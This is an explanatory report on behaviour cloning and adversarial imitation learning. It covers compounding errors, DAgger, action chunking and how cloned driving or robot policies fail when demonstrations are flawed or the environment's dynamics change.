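# Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation when demonstrations are flawed and the environment has changed

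## What are behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation, and what can change around them?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, learns a task from recordings of another person or machine doing it. Engineers use it when a behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to program or to define a score for. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add safety as a reason in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, since a robot that learns by unrestricted trial and error can make dangerous mistakes.

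Two of the best-known methods are behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation, and adversarial imitation, which has the agent practise until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Both can go wrong when the recordings contain mistakes, or when the agent's environment responds differently from the one in the recordings. The literature usually calls the source of the recordings "the expert", but "demonstrator" is safer because the source may be a person, a scripted controller or another trained system, and need not be good at the task.

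### The parts of the problem

When an agent drives a car along a winding road, the *state* is everything relevant at a given moment, including the car's position in its lane, its direction, its speed and how the road bends ahead. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a steering angle and some pressure on a pedal. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The *dynamics*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, describe how the next state $s'$ depends on the current state and action. Here they depend on things like the grip of the tyres and the weight of the car. If the dynamics change, the same policy makes the car drive differently.

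The *horizon* $T$ is the number of time steps in one episode. A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has a horizon of 600. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at each step, for instance one point for every step spent in the lane. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Some researchers use costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign. In imitation learning, the agent normally does not receive the task's reward, but researchers use it afterwards to grade the policy.

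### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as ordinary training examples for supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Given $M$ recorded pairs of state and action, training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network) that maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

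$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum is large when the policy gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

Suppose the recordings contain 100 nearly identical approaches to a yellow light, and the driver braked in 80 of them. The policy that maximises the sum of log-probabilities brakes there with probability 0.8. For steering, which is continuous, the policy's angles are often modelled as a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted angle. Maximising the log-probability then means minimising the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated angles, so the best prediction for a given state is the average of the angles the driver chose there. The formula includes neither the reward nor the dynamics, so it does not account for whether the car would stay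 on the road.

The classic early system is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The 1988 version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a human driver. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road. By 1991, as Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network was learning to copy a person from camera images and the driver's steering during about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. It then drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

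### Adversarial imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the modern form of adversarial imitation with a method usually called GAIL. The learner tries out its current policy, and a discriminator scores the resulting behaviour. The discriminator is a classifier trained to separate the demonstrator's data from the learner's, and its score is the learner's reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase this reward, so that the learner's behaviour looks more like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

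Adversarial imitation needs no further help from the demonstrator once the recordings exist. But it needs a great deal of practice, which Santana notes can be risky on a physical machine and can take a lot of computation in a simulator. Practice also brings the dynamics into training. If the learner drifts towards the verge while practising, it produces states that the recordings lack, and the discriminator can pick these out.

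### Three environments

Conditions can change at several points between the recording of demonstrations and the finished policy. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) separate three environments, which this report gives slightly plainer names. The demonstrator acts in the *demonstration environment*, the learner tries out its policy during training in the *practice environment*, and the finished policy has to work in the *deployment environment*. For a car, these might be a dry test track, a simulator and a public road in winter.

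Behaviour cloning draws only on the demonstration environment. It has no practice environment, and its first contact with the deployment environment comes when somebody switches the policy on. Adversarial imitation takes recordings from the demonstration environment and also requires a practice environment. In the conventional set-up the two are identical. They do not have to be, and so "adversarial imitation under a changed environment" can describe quite different problems:

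| Where the learner practises | Where the policy has to work | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration environment | A changed environment | A frozen policy, which no longer learns, meets dynamics it has never tried |
| The changed environment | The same changed environment | The learner can adapt, but its recordings come from other dynamics |
| Several environments with varied dynamics | One that may match none of them | Training has to cover the change in advance |

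In the top row, adversarial imitation has no more experience of the new dynamics than behaviour cloning has. Chae and colleagues tested this case by training a variant of GAIL in one simulated environment, with demonstrations from that same environment, and then changing the gravity or the mass without letting the policy learn any further. The return fell severely as either quantity moved away from its training value. This is good evidence about frozen policies, but it doesn't show how well a learner would do if it could practise under the new dynamics.

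A learner that practises in the changed environment avoids that difficulty but may be unable to reproduce the demonstrations. On an icy road, for example, no steering will keep a car on the path it could follow at the same speed on a dry road. The discriminator can then distinguish the learner from the demonstrator by the effects of the ice alone, however well the learner drives. Papers on "dynamics mismatch" between demonstrator and learner usually address this case, while papers on "robustness" tend to address a change at deployment. Success in one case does not show that a method will work in the other.

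In some intermediate cases, the learner cannot practise in the deployment environment but has some information about it. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that has full recordings of a demonstrator in the old environment, but recordings of only the states that the same demonstrator visits in the new one. Their example is public dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city, which shows how people drive there but not their steering commands.

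### Two sources of covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it encounters in use. It has two main sources here, and either can leave a car in a position where the recordings don't show what to do.

*Policy-induced shift* comes from the learner's own errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to handle yellow lights. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the cloned policy learns to rely on its own previous action. If the car then brakes by mistake, that action feeds into the next decision and the car keeps braking, even though the road and the car are the same as in the recordings.

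In 1988 Pomerleau warned that the network needed examples of recovery from mistakes as well as examples of accurate driving. A human who keeps to the middle of the road never supplies examples of recovery. For the 1991 system, Pomerleau created these by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven steps to the left and seven to the right at a quarter of a metre each, and correcting the steering direction to match. More generally, supervised learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but a policy influences its own future inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors therefore compound, with a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon.

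*Environment shift* is a change of dynamics between demonstration and deployment. In Goel and colleagues' definition, the two environments share their states, actions, costs and horizon, and differ only in how states arise and follow one another. In their example, a car that learned on dry, sunny roads crashes when it attempts a normal turn in a blizzard.

Environment shift affects even a policy that agrees with the driver in every possible state. On ice, the same steering produces a wider arc, and the car arrives near the outer edge of the bend, where it never was in the recordings. This happens without any copying error. No real clone matches the driver this completely, because its agreement with the driver rests on the recorded states. Goel and colleagues point out that if the states the demonstrator visits in the old and new environments do not overlap at all, even unlimited recordings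 from the old environment are not enough to determine what the demonstrator would do in the new one.

A learner on the icy bend can be judged by whether it does what the driver would do there, or by how well it performs the task. Goel and colleagues compare their learner with the same demonstrator acting in the new environment, and they do not assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. By that standard, a learner can succeed and still slide off the road if the driver would have slid off too. Chae and colleagues instead measure the return on the task. A claim that a method "recovers" after a change therefore means different things under the two standards.

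In practice the two sources of shift make each other worse. New dynamics push the car into unfamiliar states, the cloned policy makes errors there, and those errors take the car even further from the states in the demonstrations. But a remedy for one source does not necessarily fix the other. Extra recordings of recoveries on a dry road directly address policy-induced shift. They help on ice only where the car reaches the same states and the dry-road response is still correct.

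Inputs can also differ from those in training because the training set left out some situations. Pomerleau reports that a network trained on artificial roads with gentle bends did badly when the real test road turned sharply. The physics had not changed, and the network had made no earlier mistake.

### A fixed goal

Here, the environment's dynamics change but the goal does not, so the same behaviour earns the same reward before and after the change. If the goal changed, for example because the passenger wanted to go to another town, a flawless copy of the old drive would be useless, and the learner would need a new instruction or new demonstrations.

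Real deployments can involve several kinds of change at once. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), lists changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body, and notes that when several happen together it is hard to work out what needs adapting. Some changes to the body, such as a heavier load or a worn brake, fit the framework used here because they alter the dynamics but leave the meaning of every state and action unchanged. Adding a joint to a robot arm does not fit, because the old recordings contain no action for it.

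### Three kinds of imperfect demonstration

Flawed demonstrations can lead a learner to perform poorly. In an example from *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot copies poor attempts at hitting a puck and ends up hitting it only occasionally. Research papers often describe such demonstrations simply as "suboptimal" or "noisy", but each word covers flaws that affect a learner in different ways.

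*Random slips* are errors without a pattern, such as a twitch of the wheel. If the twitches go left as often as right, a policy that predicts the average angle cancels them out, given enough data. When the actions are separate choices, such as pedals, a driver who hits the wrong one once in a hundred times teaches the clone to give it a probability of one per cent. The clone will repeat the slip if it samples its actions from these probabilities, but not if it always takes the most probable action. Pomerleau had to guard against slips in the 1991 system, which learned from a rolling pool of 200 images. Most replacements removed images that the network already handled well. The network never handled images paired with a momentary steering mistake well, so these would have piled up. To prevent this, a third of the replacements removed images at random.

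*A consistent bad habit* is the same wrong action repeated in the same kind of state. Santana mentions demonstrators who overshoot turns because their controls are too coarse. Averaging does not remove such a habit, and more recordings from the same person only help to estimate it more precisely. Adversarial imitation does not automatically solve the problem, because its discriminator is also trained to treat the demonstrator's behaviour as the standard.

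*A mixture of better and worse demonstrators* arises when several people contribute recordings. Suppose that in one bend a good driver steers by 10 degrees and a poor one by 2. With equal amounts of data from each, the averaging policy steers by 6, which neither driver would do. The good behaviour is at least present in the data, so the task is to find it. Gammelli and colleagues describe the simplest way, which is to rank the recordings by return and keep the best. This requires a reward, which the imitation learner usually lacks. Experimenters do have one, and they use it to build mixtures of known quality. For example, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) sorted the demonstrations by true return and trained on only the best or the worst 60 to 90 per cent.

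Demonstrations that differ from one another are not necessarily flawed. In an example from Gao and colleagues, one person lifts a cup by the handle and another lifts it by the rim. Both grasps work, but a policy that averages them may miss both the handle and the rim.

Whether a habit is a flaw can depend on the dynamics. A driver who always brakes late may stop in time at every junction on a dry road, and their demonstrations will then score as well as anyone else's. On ice, the same habit will send the car into crossing traffic.

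## Why do a cloned policy's small errors compound?

A cloned policy can agree with the demonstrator on almost every recorded state and still do badly over a whole episode, because its own mistakes lead it into states the demonstrations don't cover. To isolate this shift, which the policy itself causes, suppose the environment's dynamics never change.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell derive an upper bound on the total cost these errors can add. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$ of the demonstrator's episode, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps.

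Now imagine the two of them starting in the same state and meeting the same chance events. While they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs. The learner's first departure comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, because until then it has been in the demonstrator's states. After that, the recordings guarantee nothing. At worst, the learner pays 1 at each of the $T - t + 1$ steps that remain, including the one with the mistake, where the demonstrator would have paid nothing. If $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's, then

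$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t = \epsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a first mistake can spoil.

Take a learner that errs once in a thousand steps, so $\epsilon = 0.001$, in an episode of 100 steps. If every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, the expected cost is

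$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9$$

If a mistake adds loss only at the step where it happens, and the learner stays just as accurate afterwards, the expected loss is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises this only to 0.2, but it raises the loss in the first case to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. The general bound for 100 steps is 10, about twice the loss in the first case, because it is calculated as if every mistake came at the start.

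The bound describes the worst case. In some problems, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the horizon, but on a road where mistakes are easy to correct, a clone with the same $\epsilon$ may perform almost as well as the expert.

### DAgger and recovery

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out when the cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. This depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ may be as small as the cost of a few steps on a wide, empty road, or as large as the cost of the whole episode beside a cliff.

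Suppose that the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later lets the learner choose one more action before the demonstrator takes over. If that action matches the demonstrator's, the cost stays the same; otherwise, it rises by at most $u$. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end therefore adds at most $uT\epsilon$.

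In this argument, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, but cloning only controls the error rate in those the demonstrator visits. A driver's ability to steer back from the verge doesn't help a clone that has never seen it done. The linear bound requires that recovery is possible and that the learner knows how to recover.

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to teach this. It begins by cloning the demonstrator from ordinary recordings. The learner then tries out its policy, and the demonstrator labels each state the learner visits with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and repeats the process. If the learner keeps drifting towards the verge, the data will include many examples of how to steer away from it.

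After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the best policy in the series does worse than the demonstrator over an episode by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single available policy achieves over all the states collected. When $u$ is small, this removes the quadratic term. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ is of order $T$ and the guarantee is no better than cloning's.

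Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because most laps were alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. More recordings of the planner did not fix this, but DAgger did. Its Mario covered about 3,000 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

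The drawback is that a demonstrator must stay available during training. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is often impractical, because a human has to give quick, precise commands while the learner is in control, without feeling the effects of those commands.

### When a longer horizon does no harm

The quadratic bound led many researchers to expect cloning to do worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this does not follow in general. They studied cloning with *log loss*, which is the usual objective of maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions with its sign reversed. For a demonstrator that doesn't randomise, they proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

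$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward rather than cost, $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode (the smallest is zero), $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses between. The horizon does not appear in the bound, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the learner loses at most about 8.5 per cent of $R$ whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

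This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which multiplies the worst possible loss by the chance of going wrong somewhere in the episode. The derivation above estimates that chance by adding up the error rates of all the steps. The sum is too high when mistakes cluster, because an episode with ten wrong actions counts ten times, although only the first takes the learner off the demonstrator's path. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability of *any* disagreement in an episode. This probability is the same in the demonstrator's episodes as in the learner's, so a guarantee for the demonstrator's episodes also holds when the learner acts. Minimising log loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole recorded episodes, and the chance of a disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$ however long the episodes are.

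The loss can still depend on the horizon $T$ through $R$. If the agent can earn up to one point per step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$. It is independent of the horizon only when $R$ is fixed, for instance when the agent earns a single point for arriving.

The result also requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon, so the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can have an advantage again. A demonstrator who randomises is harder to copy, because the loss then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With per-step rewards, the number of recordings needed can then grow with the square of the horizon, even for methods that query the demonstrator during training.

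Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained controllers in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and in the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the episode length and rescaled the total reward to match. As episodes grew longer, the loss stayed about level in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider.

### Three regimes of difficulty

If the candidate policies do not include the demonstrator's, some error remains however many recordings there are. This can happen because the model is too simple or because its inputs leave out something that the driver could see. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by this condition and by which states the demonstrator visits:

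- In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Enough data will drive $\epsilon$ to zero, and there is nothing left to compound.
- In the *hard* regime, it cannot, and it may also reach states that the demonstrator never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can go back to the demonstrator.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner cannot represent the policy exactly, but the demonstrator visits every state that the learner will reach at least occasionally. No state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the demonstrator.

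In the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of cloning is at most $TCu\epsilon$ or $T^2\epsilon$, whichever is smaller. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to remove the factor $C$. The learner runs its policy in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each state, and gives more weight to recordings from states that are common for it but rare for the demonstrator. If the driver wandered onto the verge once in a hundred laps but the learner often does, the recording from the verge gets a large weight. If the weights are estimated accurately, the extra cost grows linearly with the horizon, and the learner needs no new labels.

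The example of a car that keeps braking because it has just braked shows how a low average error can hide a serious fault. Suppose the driver changes pedals once every hundred steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action then agrees with the recordings 99 per cent of the time. Its errors all fall at the pedal changes, so when it drives the car itself, it never changes pedals.

In 2019, De Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to "causal misidentification", meaning that the policy relies on an effect of the driver's decision instead of its cause. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables. They attribute the failures to limited data or too restricted a model, with feedback turning the remaining error into covariate shift. On their account, enough varied data and a flexible enough model would prevent the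 failures.

Spencer and colleagues also found that popular benchmarks hardly test for compounding. With 25 demonstrations from trained controllers, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the demonstrator's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, against 4,487. The widest gap was on the four-legged Ant, where cloning scored 3,353 against 4,186, with large variation between runs. When they repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including Ho and Ermon's, had reported weak cloning, cloning gave reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. Good scores on these tasks are therefore poor evidence that a method prevents compounding. The same caution applies to the level curve that Foster and colleagues found on Walker2d, where cloning already does well.

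### Continuous actions

The analysis so far counts an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. This works for pedals or buttons, but a learner that steers by 10.001 degrees when the driver steered by 10 has made a mistake by this standard, and it will make one at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which $n$ exact samples are enough to learn a function to within about $1/n$, yet the prediction is never exactly right. Then $\epsilon$ equals 1, and the guarantees based on exact agreement give no useful bound.

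Measuring the distance between actions avoids this, but small distances can grow. A deviation that grows by 5 per cent a step is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps and about 17,000 times after 200.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that growth of this kind can occur even in stable systems. In their construction, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially if the actions don't react to it, and the system is also stable while the demonstrator controls it. Yet for any learning method that produces a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise, there is a case in which the error in use is at least of order $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling.

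The proof has two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell which environment the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any compromise the learner settles on destabilises one of the two environments, and its small errors then compound.

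In simulations of a system built this way, ordinary cloning's errors kept growing. Sending no commands or random commands gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and by the end both did better than every learned policy.

The theorem covers every method that learns from the recordings alone, even if it is also given the cost function, but not learners that practise in the environment, as adversarial imitation does. Knowing the dynamics would also help, because the learner could then rule out policies that destabilise the system. If the recordings are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, even plain cloning avoids the exponential growth. If the dynamics may be unstable, however, no choice of policy or training method avoids exponential growth in the worst case without different data.

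The results differ mainly in what they count as an error and what they assume about the learner:

| Result | What counts as an error | Main conditions | Growth of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A different action in the demonstrator's states | A fixed error rate per step | Up to $T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | A different action in the learner's states | Demonstrator on call, recovery cost at most $u$ | Up to $uT$ |
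| Foster and colleagues | Any different action in a whole episode | Demonstrator's policy available to the learner, shared parameters, no randomising | None if total reward is fixed, $T$ if reward is per step |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | The distance between continuous actions | Unknown dynamics, smooth and simple policies | Exponential in the worst case |

Walker2d also has continuous actions, and cloning did not deteriorate there as episodes grew longer. A cloned controller's errors can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, but they usually don't on standard tasks.

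### Action chunking and noise injection

Many robots that learn by cloning use *action chunking*. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, say the next ten, and the robot carries out several of them before it takes in a new observation. Chunking is meant to reduce errors, even though the robot can't respond to changes while it carries out those actions.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why action chunking can work. In a stable system, disturbances fade by themselves, but a flawed policy can react to its own deviations and amplify them. A long enough chunk of actions gives a deviation time to fade before the policy next reacts. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy's error in use then stays within a constant factor of its error on the recordings, however long the task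 runs. The robot must carry out the chunk to get this protection, rather than predict ten actions and use only the first.

Chunking depends on stability. Robot arms often have it because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. On a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, executing longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

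For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend *noise injection*. The experimenter adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands before they reach the machine, but records the intended actions. The data then include the demonstrator's corrections of small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did for steering. Noise also pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most examples of deviations in those directions. Mixing disturbed and undisturbed episodes keeps the learner accurate on the normal path as well.

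If the demonstrator can stabilise the system and both the policy and the dynamics are smooth, then for a given error on a mix of demonstrations recorded with and without injected noise, the deployed policy's error grows at most linearly with the horizon. On HalfCheetah, noise injection matched DAgger even though all the noise-injected data was collected in a single round. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable in delicate tasks.

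### What else chunking does

Two studies from August 2026 found that compounding errors only partly explain why chunking helps. Human demonstrators rely on memory. Someone opening a drawer may pause with a hand on the handle to check the grip, then pull. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a policy given only the latest one or two camera frames cannot track how long it has waited, and may pull too early or too late. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

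*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the demonstrator. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, one scripted demonstrator acted only on what the policy could see, while another had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies trained on the first did best when they took a new observation after every action. Policies trained on the second did best with action chunks of intermediate length, as did those trained on human recordings. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human demonstrators.

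Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless demonstrator did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that compounding matters when data are scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length changed little. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which the demonstrator takes over where a failure begins, shifted that length slightly for the memoryless demonstrator and not noticeably for the other demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the tool-hanging result of Zhang and colleagues reflects either a small training set or a demonstrator that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. Keeping only such a demonstrator's successes can make its behaviour look dependent on the past.

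Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give compounding a larger role but explain it differently. A common account is that chunking shortens the task, because the policy makes fewer decisions. They compared it with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. This does not reduce the number of decisions at all. Success rates on 90 simulated tasks called Libero-90, and on the tool-hanging task, were as follows:

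| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| New observation for every action | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunking | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Delayed observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Delay chosen at random at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

An older observation comes from a time when the learner had drifted less, so it is more likely to resemble the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in systems where deviations do not grow unless the actions differ, either a delay of $k$ steps or a chunk of $k$ actions lowers the worst-case growth from order $2^T$ to order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. On the tool-hanging task, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunking, but varying the delay at random recovered nearly all of it. Their explanation is that a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, and so works like a group of predictors whose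 errors partly cancel.

The two studies disagree about how much the demonstrator's memory matters. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between the benefit of chunking and their measure of how much the demonstrator relied on the past. Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the demonstrator, but most of their comparisons used at least 200 demonstrations. Libero has only 50 per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding mattered when data was scarce.

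The obvious alternative is to give the policy a longer memory, but how well this works also depends on the amount of data. Lazzati and colleagues report that such policies usually perform very poorly, and the braking example shows one way a record of the past can mislead. Zeng and colleagues tested policies with long memories using the scripted demonstrator that had hidden plans. When these policies took new observations after every few actions, they still struggled at 200 demonstrations, but at 1,000 they reached 93.2 per cent success, against 90.6 per cent for the best policy with a short memory and longer chunks.

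## Why can a cloned policy act too forcefully when the environment changes?

A change in dynamics can make a policy fail even when it has copied the demonstrator without error, whereas compounding errors begin with a copying error. For example, the copied actions may become *too forceful*, meaning larger, faster or more committed than the new dynamics warrant. A committed action is one that is hard to reverse, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. An action is too forceful if a gentler or more tentative one would have done the task better in the new environment.

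A policy can be too forceful in one respect and too weak in another. A car that enters an icy bend at its dry-road speed is going too fast, but its steering corrections are too small because the same turn of the wheel now moves the car less.

### Actions without their effects

Suppose a driver slows to 30 km/h for a certain bend because the tyres grip at that speed on a dry road. A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns the speed but not the reason for it, so on ice the car brakes to 30 km/h again and slides. The recordings usually contain the effect of each action, because they include the next state, but the training objective doesn't use it.

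*State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling et al., 2019) gives the example of a slow robot imitating a fast one in a maze. The slow robot can't carry out the same actions, but the route is still worth following. In the paper's simulations, copying led cloned policies into dangerous states on two of six modified robot bodies. On the other four, they only moved less efficiently.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-F*, trained a network to decide how hard a simulated humanoid robot's hands should push, pull or grip. When trained by behaviour cloning, the network copied a teacher program that calculated the right force from the object's true mass. The clone closely matched the teacher's commands in the states it visited, but on four of the five tasks it did only slightly better than a robot with no force command. When lifting a box, it commanded 37 newtons, but only about 8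 reached the box. The training objective could not measure this shortfall because it only compared the clone's commands with the teacher's.

The exception was dragging a crate, where the clone completed every episode. This task takes a nearly constant pull, which the teacher's formula already gave correctly. The clone may have struggled on the other tasks partly because, unlike the teacher, it didn't know the object's mass. In this case the delivered force was too small, but a clone that doesn't account for the effects of its actions can also deliver too much.

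*SAIL* (2025), which describes a way to run cloned policies faster than their demonstrations, trains the policy to predict the positions the robot reached instead of those the operator commanded. At higher speed, the low-level controller that moves the robot makes different tracking errors, which put the robot in unfamiliar states. The reached positions depend less on the controller than the commanded positions do.

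Recorded positions don't include how hard the demonstrator pressed. Suppose a robot wipes a table by following recorded positions, and its controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. If the new table is 1 cm higher, the hand presses about 10 newtons harder, and if it is 1 cm lower, the hand may not touch it. *Impedance Cloning* (2026) notes more generally that policies of this kind have no built-in compliance, meaning they don't give way when the environment differs from the demonstrations. A cloned policy that outputs forces can cope better with a higher table, but its forces may be wrong when the friction changes.

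### A correction that overshoots

A small example shows how an exact copy can fail. A car has drifted sideways from the middle of its lane. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the middle at step $t$, in metres, and $u_t$ the steering correction. One unit of correction moves the car $b$ metres sideways in one step, so $b$ describes the dynamics. The driver steers against the drift in proportion to its size, with gain $k$:

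$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies the car's distance from the middle by $1 - bk$. If this factor is negative, the car crosses to the other side. The distance shrinks only if the factor is between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $0 < bk < 2$.

In the demonstration environment, $b = 1$. A good demonstrator with $k = 1$ has a factor of 0 and returns to the middle in one step. A flawed demonstrator with $k = 1.5$ oversteers and has a factor of $-0.5$. Starting 1 m left of the middle, this driver moves to 0.5 m right of it, then 0.25 m left, and soon settles. Someone grading the two drivers would notice the flawed driver's slight wobble but would consider both drivers safe.

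Suppose the deployment car has more responsive steering, with $b = 1.5$. An exact copy of the good driver has a factor of $-0.5$, so it wobbles and settles. An exact copy of the flawed driver has a factor of $-1.25$, so it swings from 1 m on the left to 1.25 m on the right, then to 1.56 m on the left. After ten steps it would be more than 9 m from the middle.

This failure can happen without any copying error because, as Santana notes, even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly. The flawed driver's habit had already removed most of the safety margin. With a gain of $k$, the car stays stable until $b$ reaches $2/k$, which is 2 for the good driver but only 1.33 for the flawed one. A driver who knew that $b$ had risen to 1.5 would lower the gain to about 0.67 and again return to the middle in one step. The clone keeps the old gain because it has no record that the correction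 was meant to end in the middle of the lane.

Real clones make copying errors, which may go unnoticed in the old environment. If a copy of the good driver has a gain of 1.4 instead of 1, its factor at $b = 1$ is $-0.4$ and the car still settles quickly. At $b = 1.5$ the factor is $-1.1$, and the swings grow.

The growing swings also carry the car outside the data. If the flawed driver's recordings all start within 1 m of the middle, they contain no larger distances, but the copy exceeds 1 m on its first step. Beyond that distance, the recordings no longer determine the policy's output. The correction might stop growing, and the car would then swing forever between 1 m on one side and 1.25 m on the other. Or the correction might point the wrong way and send the car off the road. Goel and colleagues point out that a conventional clone has to choose an action in every state, however little its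 demonstrations cover that state, unless its designers give it a way to stop.

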